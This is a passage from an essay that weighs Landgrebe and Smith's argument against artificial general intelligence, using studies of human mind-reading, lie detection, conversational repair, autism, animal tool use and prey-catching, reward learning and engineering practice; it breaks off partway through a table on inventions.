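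A score of 20 or 30 per cent falls far short of an adequate and synoptic model of another person's mind, but it doesn't mean that the conversation went badly. Hodges and Kezer mention plans for dinner among the thoughts that people keep to themselves, and a listener loses nothing by missing those. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) compares guessing thoughts to memorising phone numbers, which is sometimes useful but would be a waste of effort for every number one came across.

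Some mistakes about what others are thinking do matter. Ickes found that abusive husbands tended to believe that women were constantly having critical and rejecting thoughts about men. This belief made them worse at judging what a woman was thinking and, in their own minds, justified the abuse. The test measures how well people guess thoughts, not how well they treat each other, so it shows only that people can hold a conversation without knowing most of what the other person is thinking.

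### Spotting lies

People do hardly better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who judged statements by 4,435 others. They left out studies in which the judges knew the speaker, had special training or used aids such as a polygraph. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the judges averaged 54 per cent. Judges correctly identified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

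This would be alarming if half of what people said in daily life were false. But if one statement in twenty is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 95 per cent of the time, while a judge with the average rates from the experiments is right only about 60 per cent of the time. So trusting people unless there is a reason not to is a good policy where most of them are honest, and it needs no theory of how liars behave. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty in this way, and examines the consequences of the experiments' usual half-and-half mix of truths and lies.

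The policy works badly against a skilled fraudster, because the loss from believing one lie can outweigh the benefit of believing many true statements. But outside the laboratory, people rarely have to decide immediately whether to believe someone, with only the speaker's manner to go on. For example, a landlord can ask for a reference, and a shopkeeper can hold a banknote up to the light.

### Predicting how lives will turn out

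Forecasting over several years is a different task, and researchers have tried it with far more data than anyone has about a neighbour. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study. They built their models on data from some of the families, and the organisers tested the predictions on data the teams had not seen. Some teams started from social theory and others from a large number of variables, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy*. The organisers reported in 2020 that even the best entries predicted poorly and hardly beat a simple model with a few variables.

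Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no questions, about layoffs, job training and eviction. Only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted. A model that predicts no evictions is therefore right about 94 per cent of the time, but it's useless to a charity that wants to know which families to help.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) note in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that predictions of life outcomes can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in AI. They interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why.

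Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably count this result in their favour, because it is what one would expect if nobody can model a human life well enough to predict it. But people can still deal with others whose lives they can't predict. An aunt with a spare room can take in a family after an eviction that neither she nor any of the 160 teams foresaw. The challenge didn't test whether the families' friends and relatives would have predicted better or worse than the statistical models, but they wouldn't need to predict an eviction to help after it.

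### Asking and correcting

If people guess so badly, something else must keep their conversations going. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied how people deal with misunderstandings as they arise. They filmed relatives and friends talking informally in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they counted 2,053 occasions, about one every 1.4 minutes, when a listener signalled a problem with what someone had just said.

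Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three methods. They asked an open question such as "Huh?", asked about one part of the message ("Who?"), or offered their own interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific method they could. The estimated chance that a listener would use an open question was 39 per cent in ordinary conditions and 78 per cent when there was noise. If one attempt at repair failed, the next was usually more specific. On average, the question and its answer together took no longer than the remark they repaired.

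Repair works by feedback, like the Watt governor. The listener only needs to notice that something has gone wrong, not to predict what the speaker will say. Noticing this still takes some understanding of the conversation. A person who asks "Who?" has understood that the remark was about somebody and realized that she doesn't know who it was. Repair also requires a speaker who is present and willing to help. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users there often start a repair that nobody completes.

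Feedback is also limited because people cannot correct a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking*, show how easily this happens. In the last of their 25 experiments, they recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Another group spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements, without using the scale.

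| What predictors did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Average error in points | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined being their partner | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Choosing answers at random would give about three exact predictions, so after ten years together, predictors did better than chance by only about two. Those who spent five minutes asking questions got nearly four more right. When predictors had asked about only half of the statements, they improved on that half and not on the rest. Yet the predictors who hadn't asked were almost as confident as those who had. People cope partly by getting information from one another, but they don't always know when they need it.

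### Controlling a system without being able to explain it

Feedback also lets people control things that they can't describe. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run small simulated systems on a computer. The best-known is a sugar factory. The player chooses how many workers to employ, sees how much sugar the factory produces, and tries to bring output to a target and keep it there. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tonnes, the hidden rule is

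new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + *r*,

where *r* is −1, 0 or 1 at random.

Under this rule, output can swing up and down even if the workforce stays constant. Ignoring *r*, suppose output was 6 and the player employs 8 units of workers. Output rises to 10. If she keeps the workforce at 8, output falls back to 6, then returns to 10, and keeps alternating. To hold output at 9, she has to reach 9 and then employ 9 units of workers.

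Practice made people significantly better at controlling these systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Dienes and Berry (1997) cite this among several findings that people can learn to reach and maintain a target without being able to freely describe how to make the decisions.

This doesn't prove that the players had no model. They may have remembered a few useful pairings, such as employing 9 when output is 9, without working out the rule. Good players also keep the factory close to its target, so they see less of how it behaves elsewhere and can say less about it. And the factory runs on one short equation with a little randomness, which makes it a logic system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, so players who controlled it were not controlling a complex system. But the experiments do show that skilled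 control is not evidence of a model the controller could write down, so if someone gets on well with a difficult colleague, we can't infer that she has a good theory of him.

### Theory, simulation and direct perception

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people understand one another. When a dinner guest glances at the clock and reaches for her bag, the host realises that she wants to go home.

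According to *theory theory*, he infers this from an informal theory of how minds work, which includes generalizations such as that people who look at clocks are often thinking about the time and that people who want to leave collect their things. According to *simulation theory*, the host imagines being in her place, notices what he would want, and attributes that wish to her. Defenders of *direct perception* think he usually does neither, because he can see her impatience in the way she moves. Many of them add that understanding takes place in the interaction, as host and guest adjust to each other. This view is close to dynamical coupling and to Martinelli's idea of immediate access to the world.

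Theory theory requires a model of other people, though a rough one is enough. Simulation doesn't require a theory of how minds work, because the host uses his own mind instead, but he still has to know enough about the guest's situation to imagine it. Direct perception requires no inner model, except perhaps in the minimal sense in which a doorstop has one under Virgo and colleagues' theorem.

The experiments suggest that people use a mixture of theory and simulation. Hodges and Kezer describe a study in which people guessed the thoughts of new mothers. Those who relied more on stereotypes, such as that new mothers are short of sleep, were more accurate, so they seem to have been using a simple theory. *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* gives more support to simulation. In its five experiments, people estimated how a stranger had felt about each of 50 pictures. They were substantially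 more accurate when they looked at the pictures themselves than when they watched the stranger's face, although they overestimated how much they had learned from the face. This is also some evidence against direct perception, at least for feelings that show only in a face.

Eyal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because imagining another person's point of view made people slightly less accurate overall across the 25 experiments. The results probably differ because the people who saw the pictures had new information, while those who only imagined had to rely on what they already believed. Simulation seems to work well when people can put themselves in the same situation, but much less well when they have to imagine it.

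The objection doesn't depend on which account is right, because the host doesn't have an adequate and synoptic mathematical model of his guest on any of them. But Landgrebe and Smith's defenders could draw a reply from simulation theory.

### The reply that people are the same kind of system

People may predict one another by using their own brains as models, much as engineers test a small copy of a wing in a wind tunnel instead of solving the equations for the airflow. Human brains are similar enough that someone can predict how a friend will take bad news by imagining getting it themselves, without describing either brain mathematically. A computer has no human brain to use in this way, so it would have to calculate the friend's reaction.

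This reply is better than the appeal to complexity alone, because a hurricane is also complex but can't stand in for a friend. It doesn't depend on anything non-physical, and it explains why people might understand one another without a model when a machine could not. The experiments with the 50 pictures support it, since people's own reactions were a good guide to a stranger's.

However, it covers only part of what people cope with. People can't predict the weather by imagining themselves in its place, and they learn little about the stock market that way. They deal with both through rules of thumb, forecasts and precautions, none of which requires a brain to resemble the thing it is dealing with. The reply therefore has to be that human *social* life is closed to machines, a narrower claim than that of the coping argument.

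According to *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, Stinson and Ickes found in 1992 that male friends guessed each other's thoughts better than strangers did. Similarity in personality did not explain the difference, which they attributed to what the friends had already learned about each other.

Eyal and colleagues' data on couples provide another test. If the predictors who received no special instructions had given their own opinions as their partner's, the average correlation between prediction and truth would have been 0.31. Their actual predictions reached 0.50, so knowing their partner added a good deal to what they could infer from their own opinions. But Eyal and colleagues also mention a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had relied entirely on their own preferences.

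### Dealings between unlike minds

If people understand one another mainly because their brains are alike, they should have more trouble understanding creatures less like them. A dog relies heavily on smells that its owner can hardly imagine, and it has no language in which to describe them. Yet a shepherd and a collie can move a flock across a hillside, and a blind person can trust a guide dog at a busy crossing, through training, agreed signals and long familiarity. An owner can predict that her dog will stop at a lamp-post without knowing what the post smells like to the dog.

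A defender can rightly reply that dogs, like people, are mammals. They get hungry and frightened, they play, and for thousands of years people have bred the ones that were easiest to live with. Imagining a dog's fear of fireworks probably does help its owner. But beekeepers also work with bees, whose brains are far less like ours. A beekeeper knows that smoke calms the hive and that slow movements are safer than quick ones, and imagining being a bee adds little to that. The animal cases show that likeness is unnecessary for many kinds of interaction, but they don't show this for conversation.

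Studies of autistic and non-autistic people come closer to conversation. Researchers long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a deficit in understanding others. On the "double empathy" account, the difficulty is mutual and arises because autistic and non-autistic people communicate differently. If so, it should disappear when autistic people talk to one another. The shared-nature reply also suggests this.

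*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, by Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, tested this in 2020 with a version of the game Telephone. It divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic and three alternated between the two. A researcher read the first person a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure. That person retold it to the second, and so on down the chain. People passed on an average of 12.96 details in the autistic chains and 12.40 in the non-autistic ones, but only 8.92 in the mixed chains. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport with their neighbours than people in non-autistic chains did.

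This is weaker evidence for the reply than it first appears, because there were only three chains of each kind and the figures leave some doubt about where the information was lost. Crompton and colleagues describe the decline as steeper in the mixed chains, but their regression gives a loss of about 1.6 details per person in the mixed chains and 2.2 in the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains did worse mainly because they started lower. The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher, so the early loss can't be due to a failure to understand an autistic speaker. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these people may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story for an autistic listener. When they allowed for the low start by counting each score as a share of the first person's, the mixed chains still did worse, but by a smaller margin.

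A much larger replication did not find the effect. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of six that were autistic, non-autistic or mixed. They agreed their hypotheses and methods with the journal before collecting the data. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. The researchers expected the mixed chains to do worse, but found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain on either task. The data favoured a model that ignored the kind of chain by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, which the researchers had not predicted.

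Unlike accuracy, rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains. People also tended to report more rapport when they knew whether the others in their chain were autistic. So people with different kinds of minds may be less comfortable with each other but still communicate just as accurately.

The replication's participants were younger and more varied than those in the earlier study, and the first person in each chain watched a video instead of listening to a researcher. Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and background may have hidden an effect of autism, or that some autistic participants were working hard to fit in. They also point out that retelling a story is simpler than a conversation, in which each person has to respond to the other. The mixed pairs might have had more trouble with a conversation.

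Ickes mentioned to Bye that researchers at Ghent University had found that people diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome, now part of the autism spectrum, were somewhat less accurate than others at guessing the thoughts of strangers on videotape. The gap was smaller when the strangers' conversation had a clear structure, such as an interview with prepared questions. The predictable setting apparently helped these viewers infer some of what they could not pick up in other ways.

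These studies give the shared-nature reply little support over the range of differences they cover, but that range is narrow. Autistic and non-autistic people all have human brains and bodies, and they usually share a language and much of the same upbringing. A defender can fairly say that a computer differs from a person far more than any two people differ from each other, and that no experiment with human pairs can show what would happen when the difference is that large. Having been sad may also be necessary for comforting a friend properly.

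That conjecture is reasonable, but it is about which resources a good conversation partner needs, and people evidently have several. They listen to the words, remember what they have learned about the person, ask when something is unclear and correct themselves when they are wrong. Anyone defending the reply would have to show that these are not enough without a human brain, and conversation with AI systems tests that more directly than any study of human pairs.

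## Studies of how animals learn and act without a full model

Landgrebe and Smith use the example of a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error to argue that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it. Their critics can use the same example, because the parrot succeeds without a mathematical model of its forest. But Landgrebe and Smith don't describe a particular bird, and experiments on crows and parrots suggest that such mastery is rare.

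### What Scheler's definition requires

The parrot fits Scheler's definition of intelligence as a sudden, suitable response, without trial and error, to a situation new to the animal and its species. In the translation Landgrebe and Smith use, the solution is also "determined instinctively". This is puzzling, because instincts prepare a species for situations it has met many times. The phrase makes more sense if instinct supplies the goal, such as getting food, and the animal works out how to reach it.

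Scheler wrote in the 1920s, soon after the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees. In the best known of these, a chimpanzee called Sultan joined two pieces of bamboo into a pole long enough to reach some bananas. This case does not fit the definition neatly. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Sultan first handled the pieces for over an hour, and that a person poked a finger into the hollow end of one as a hint. The next day, Sultan did not immediately join the pieces again.

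### Joining sticks and bending wire

Von Bayern and colleagues gave a similar problem to eight wild-caught New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild. Food lay on a track inside a transparent box with a narrow slot. When the crows had long sticks, all eight pushed the food out on their first trial. The researchers then left them only pieces that were too short to reach the food, some hollow and others thin enough to fit inside the hollow ones. Each crow had up to six trials of at most 12 minutes each.

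Four of the eight crows joined two pieces and got the food, after handling the pieces for about four to six minutes. One had made no unrewarded attempts to join pieces, and the others had made three, seven and ten. The remaining four kept poking at the food with pieces that could not reach it. In a later test, a single short piece could reach the food on some trials. The successful crows used a joined tool first on 79 per cent of the trials that required one and on 29 per cent of those that did not, though the difference was statistically significant for only two crows. One crow later built tools from three and four pieces.

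Von Bayern and colleagues doubt that the crows found the solution by accident, because they pushed the pieces firmly together and took the assembled tool straight to the box. They suggest that the crows may have simulated the tool mentally, but say the processes "remain opaque". By Scheler's standard, at most one of the eight crows behaved intelligently, and even that one succeeded only on its second trial.

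It is also hard to know what is new to a species. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers thought she had invented this spontaneously. But Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, report that wild crows routinely bend their tools, so Betty may have been applying an existing habit to an unfamiliar material.

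Goffin's cockatoos make a better test, because these parrots nest in existing tree holes and do not habitually use tools in the wild. In *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) gave 13 of them Betty's problem, with pipe cleaners for wire. None solved it on the first trial, but three eventually made working hooks. One of the three, Moneypenny, had never had a ready-made hook to use and first succeeded in her ninth session. In earlier studies that Laumer and colleagues cite, children up to the age of five failed the problem, and most did not succeed until they were eight.

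The closest match to Landgrebe and Smith's parrot is a cockatoo called Figaro. In *Innovative composite tool use by Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)*, Osuna-Mascaró, Mundry and colleagues (2022) built a box in which a bird had to insert a ball and then push it with a stick to whichever side held a nut. Three of 11 cockatoos learned to do this reliably, and two more managed it occasionally. Figaro solved it on his first trial and later needed only about five seconds. But he explored the box for more than eight minutes before his first success, and he was already the most experienced tool user in the group. In *Goffin's Cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) Can Solve a Novel Problem*, Bobrowicz, O'Hara and colleagues (2021) found that cockatoos skilled with tools could apply a relevant memory to a partly new problem even when another memory was misleading.

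Some parrots do meet the requirement of novelty. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review from December 2025, describes a captive kea, a New Zealand parrot, that had lost its upper beak and began preening itself with a pebble. Few kea can have faced that problem before. But we can't tell from the pebble use alone how much trial and error preceded it.

### Raising the water level

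In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) tested how much real crows understand about this. They first trained six New Caledonian crows to drop stones down a tube, which the species is not known to do in the wild. The crows then had 20 trials at each of several tasks in which a piece of meat floated out of reach.

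| Choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Tube of water or tube of sand | 76% |
| Sinking or floating objects | 88% |
| Solid or hollow objects | 89% |
| High water in a wide tube or hopelessly low water in a narrow one | 87% |
| Narrow or wide tube with equal water levels | 56% (first drop only) |
| Tube with a hidden connection to the food, or one without | 49% |

The crows did well on the first four tasks, though in the fourth every crow began by dropping at least three objects into the tube where they couldn't help. They did no better than chance on the last two. In the fifth task, they still got their meat from the wide tube, but it took about seven objects instead of two. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the birds may follow a rule of thumb that objects dropped into water make it rise, which would explain why they ignored the width of the tube. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable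 Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) reports that in a modified version of the tasks, some crows did distinguish the volumes of the tubes, and one of five solved the task with the hidden connection.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is understanding. Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018) attribute the birds' success largely to trial and error. They pooled data from five articles on crows, rooks and jays in the Aesop's Fable task and analysed every drop. In the choice between water and sand, they estimate that the average bird had about a 35 per cent chance of choosing water at the start, not reliably different from chance, and about an 85 per cent chance after 60 drops. After a drop into water, a bird chose water again about 83 per cent of the time. After a drop into sand, it chose water only 40 per cent of the time, so it seemed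 to learn from success but not from failure. A habit of staying at the same tube could explain part of this pattern. The birds also did not learn later tasks any faster than earlier ones, although one would expect them to if they had grasped a general principle.

Given solid and hollow objects, the birds strongly preferred the solid ones from the first drop and did not improve. They may have understood the task or simply liked solid objects. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* supports the second explanation for New Caledonian crows, though not for children. But in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) found that crows learned which objects worked in water but failed to learn when the link between object and food was arbitrary. If they had learned only by associating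 objects with food, both tasks should have been equally easy.

Neither side in this dispute credits the crows with more than a partial grasp of how water behaves. That is enough for the proves-too-much objection, but the experiments also raise a problem for using Scheler's definition as a standard for machines. Landgrebe and Smith define AGI by coping, and animals evidently cope through inherited habits, exploration and fast learning as well as occasional sudden solutions. If only sudden solutions without trial and error count as intelligence, then most of the crows and cockatoos in these experiments showed no intelligence, and neither does a five-year-old working with a pipe cleaner. A machine could then cope as well as they do without being intelligent in Scheler's sense.

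Landgrebe and Smith can still point out that nobody has explained what happened in the four successful crows, which needed very few attempts for birds that had never seen a syringe. This supports their claim that nobody could copy a crow's brain, but a crow that needed a few attempts is poor evidence that trial and error is the wrong way for a machine to learn.

### Catching without predicting

Some skills that seem to require prediction do not involve it. Someone running to catch a high ball can use a method that relies only on what she sees, which is much easier than working out where the ball will land from its speed, its spin and the wind. Suppose a ball travels horizontally towards her at 15 metres a second, stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres from where it started. At each moment, the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her is the tangent of the angle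 at which she looks up.

| Where she stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres away (the ball will pass over her) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 metres away (the ball will reach her) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 metres away (the ball will fall short) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Without air resistance, the ratio of height to remaining distance rises at a constant rate if she is in the right place. After *t* seconds, the height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) and the remaining distance is *u*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *T* the time in the air and *u* the horizontal speed. The ratio is therefore *gt*/2*u*. If its rise speeds up, she should back away, and if its rise slows down, she should run forwards. She doesn't need to know *g*, *T* or *u*.

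McLeod, Reed and Dienes defend a more general version of this rule, which also covers balls that pass to one side. The fielder keeps the angle of her gaze rising at a decreasing rate and controls how fast she has to turn to keep the ball in view. They programmed a simulated fielder to do this, and its path was indistinguishable from the paths of real fielders chasing balls thrown on the same trajectories.

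Dogs seem to do something similar with Frisbees, which swerve more than balls. For *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* (2004), Shaffer and colleagues attached tiny cameras to the heads of two dogs and got 30 usable throws, according to the news service HealthDay. The dogs ran so that the image of the Frisbee moved in a straight line at a constant speed. When the Frisbee sharply changed direction, a dog kept the image on the old line until it apparently no longer could, then settled on a new one, so it didn't have to foresee gusts of wind.

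Two dogs are a small sample, and the exact rule is in dispute. In *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes argue that the straight-line rule would send human fielders forwards for some balls that will land behind them. Their own rule does not predict the landing point either, so both accounts explain how an animal can meet a flying object without a model of its path.

### Models in a small brain

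Animals do sometimes use models. Dragonflies catch other insects in mid-air, and Robert Olberg and colleagues reported success rates of up to 97 per cent in 2000. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2014, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues tracked the head and body of hunting dragonflies. They found that the head turned in step with the drift of the prey's image across the eye. If a dragonfly only reacted to what it saw, its head would turn after the drift had begun, so the dragonfly must have been predicting the drift.

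Mischiati and colleagues conclude that dragonflies use several internal models. A *forward model* predicts what a movement will do. Here it would predict how turning the body will shift the image of the prey, so that the dragonfly can turn its head the other way in time. An *inverse model* works backwards from a result the dragonfly needs to the movement that will produce it. The dragonfly also predicts how the prey will move, and uses vision to react when the prey does something unexpected.

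The models dragonflies use are very limited. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) reports that dragonflies seem to steer by keeping three things constant: they stay directly below their prey, line their bodies up with its direction of flight and keep their gaze on it. They then only have to match the prey's speed and climb. A fly is a complex system by any of Landgrebe and Smith's criteria, but the dragonfly needs to predict only the fly's movement over a very short time, and can correct the prediction when it is wrong. Dragonflies are therefore evidence both against the view that coping never involves models and against the view that it requires complete ones.

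### Learning from surprise

Animals also have to learn which events are worth pursuing, and one explanation is a rule that takes a single line of arithmetic. The *reward-prediction error* is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The rule is to change the expectation by a fixed share of the error:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation),

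where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets a drop of juice. Let the juice be worth 1 and α be 0.5. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the error is 1. Half of this is added to the expectation, which becomes 0.5. As the expectation grows, the light itself becomes good news, because the monkey had no way to predict it. A fuller version of the rule, called temporal-difference learning, also counts the light's unexpected arrival as an error. On the fifth trial in the table, the juice fails to arrive.

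| Trial | Expectation when the light comes on | Error at the light | Error at the time of the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 (no juice) | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.94 |

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded much the same pattern in monkey brain cells that release the chemical dopamine. Before learning, the cells fired in a burst when the juice came. After learning, they fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matched temporal-difference learning, which computer scientists had developed independently.

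The rule also explains why animals sometimes fail to learn about a reliable signal. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock was coming, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned very little about the light, although the shock always followed it. They already expected the shock because of the noise, so there was no error to learn from.

Some researchers doubt that dopamine signals this particular error. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine in mice better fits a rule that works back from a reward to its likely causes, though that rule is also computable.

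An animal that learns this way doesn't need to know why the light and the juice go together. It keeps one number for each signal, and if the experimenter changes the arrangement, prediction errors return and the animal adjusts the number again. A change in the world therefore makes the animal's expectations wrong for a while, but its way of forming them still works.

Landgrebe and Smith have two good replies. The first is that an equation can describe a brain cell without the cell computing anything, just as planets follow equations without solving them. This doesn't affect the objection, since a computer can follow the rule whether or not monkeys compute it. The second reply is more serious. The rule assumes that the animal has already picked out the light as worth noticing, which may be the hardest part in a forest full of lights. It explains how animals learn the value of a signal, but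 not how they find the signals, let alone how a crow comes to push one piece of syringe into another.

### Coupling instead of computing

Defenders of dynamical coupling think the search for such rules assumes a mistaken view of how animals act. They hold that an animal's brain, body and surroundings continuously change one another, and that skilled behaviour comes from this interaction rather than from taking in data, calculating and then acting. Simon reads Landgrebe and Smith as adding that nobody can model these couplings well enough to reproduce them in a computer.

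In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the Watt governor, with its two spinning arms and steam valve, the standard example of control without computation. He compared it with an imaginary governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target speed, calculates how far to turn the valve, turns it and repeats. In the real governor, the engine's speed and the angle of the arms continuously affect each other, with no separate steps. Van Gelder suggested that thinking might be more like this than like the steps of a program.

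The arms nevertheless follow an equation. If θ is their angle from the vertical, ω the speed at which they spin, *l* their length and *r* a measure of friction, then

acceleration of θ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* × (speed of θ).

The spin drives the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction slows them. They come to rest at the angle where cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²). Arms 30 centimetres long settle at 45 degrees when they spin about 65 times a minute, and at 60 degrees when they spin about 77 times.

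Anyone can put this equation into a computer, and Simon's answer to the coupling reply relies on such cases. He notes that the governor is a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's own standards, and argues in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that computers can run many of the models dynamical theorists have proposed. One of his examples is the Hopfield network, a set of simple connected units that drive one another towards stored patterns. Given half of a stored pattern, the network settles into the whole.

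A simulated governor doesn't control any steam, as a defender may object, but it would if the computer were connected to a speed sensor and a motor on the valve. A car's cruise control works this way and holds a steady speed uphill. Like van Gelder's imaginary governor, it takes its readings one after another, but the car's speed changes so little between them that the gaps make no practical difference.

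The rules for catching are couplings too, because the runner's movement changes what she sees and what she sees changes her movement. McLeod, Reed and Dienes's fielder was a computer program. *The Frisbee Catching Simulation* uses another program, which its author first designed to catch baseballs. That program also produces image paths like those of the dogs. Michael McBeath, who worked on the dog study, and three other researchers published a strategy in 2006 for mobile robots to intercept ground balls. So coping by coupling does not show that an animal does something a machine cannot do.

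### What would show that a machine cannot do it

A coupling would be beyond digital machines if it depended on differences too fine for any of them to register. A computer stores each quantity to a limited number of decimal places, while a voltage in a nerve cell can vary continuously. But nerve cells are noisy. If random fluctuations change a voltage in the third decimal place, the animal can't rely on the tenth. To defend the reply on this ground, someone would have to find a skill that survives the noise but fails when a device rounds the signal by less than the noise changes it. The same difficulty arises for uncomputable processes such as Pour-El and Richards's wave, since a brain would have to use exact values that noise would blur.

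Speed could be another obstacle. A dragonfly turns its head to compensate for a turn of its body within about 4 milliseconds, and reacts to a swerve by its prey within about 50 milliseconds. Electronic controllers are easily fast enough for one such adjustment. They might not be fast enough for everything a brain does at once, but showing that would require counting the operations involved rather than just appealing to "coupling".

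Researchers could also look for evidence by replacing parts of living systems. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, processes it digitally and stimulates the hearing nerve. Many deaf people with one can follow a conversation, although a small computer is part of their coupling with the speaker. A pacemaker senses each heartbeat and stimulates the heart when a beat is late. If such replacements always failed, however closely they matched the original's signals, while transplanted living tissue succeeded, that would be good evidence that something about living tissue matters beyond the signals it passes on.

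These devices replace small parts, and the person's own brain does the rest. A defender can fairly say that understanding depends on how thousands of couplings work together in a living animal that has to find food and avoid being eaten, and that it doesn't happen in the ear. Nobody has a list of the couplings in a crow, let alone a description of how they fit together. But this gap rules out a capable machine only if the engineering premise is true.

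## What applied science has built without a predictive model

The emulation argument depends on the engineering premise. Landgrebe and Smith say in their 2024 reply to the critics that engineering an artefact to meet given requirements is "possible only when we have a mathematical model" that predicts its behaviour. They don't argue for this premise there, and other remarks in the reply conflict with it.

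Landgrebe and Smith's remark that people can create intelligence by having children does little to weaken their argument, since parents aren't engineers. Their remark about tyres is harder to reconcile with it. In *What is a machine?*, another contribution to the *Cosmos + Taxis* issue, Schulz and Hastings had taken the book to mean that a machine must have a mathematical model with which engineers can predict and verify what it does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the book doesn't say this. They say engineers need some way of testing a machine, but it need not be mathematical. As an example, they say that nobody has a mathematical model of how friction from the tyres slows a car or an aeroplane.

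Engineers have a formula for the grip of a tyre. They call it the Magic Formula because its shape comes from fitting curves to measurements rather than from physics. They have to build and test a new kind of tyre before they can find the formula's coefficients for it.

The engineering premise could mean that builders need a predictive model before they build something, or only that they need some way to predict what it will do before they rely on it. The second, weaker claim is sensible advice, but the emulation argument depends on the first, because builders could satisfy the second by making an intelligent machine and then testing it.

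Landgrebe and Smith (2019) make an earlier version of the stronger claim in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They start from Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". They infer that no machine will develop anything like human intentions until people know how to tell it to, which would take a mathematical model of intentions. But people can order a machine to find something without knowing what it is. A locksmith who has forgotten a safe's four-digit code can build a device that opens the safe by trying all 10,000 codes.

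### Engines, medicines and aircraft

Inventors have often made things work long before anyone could explain them.

| Invention | What worked | What its makers had to go on | When an explanation came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712 | Condensing steam leaves a vacuum, and the air then pushes a piston into it | Sadi Carnot analysed heat engines in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850 |
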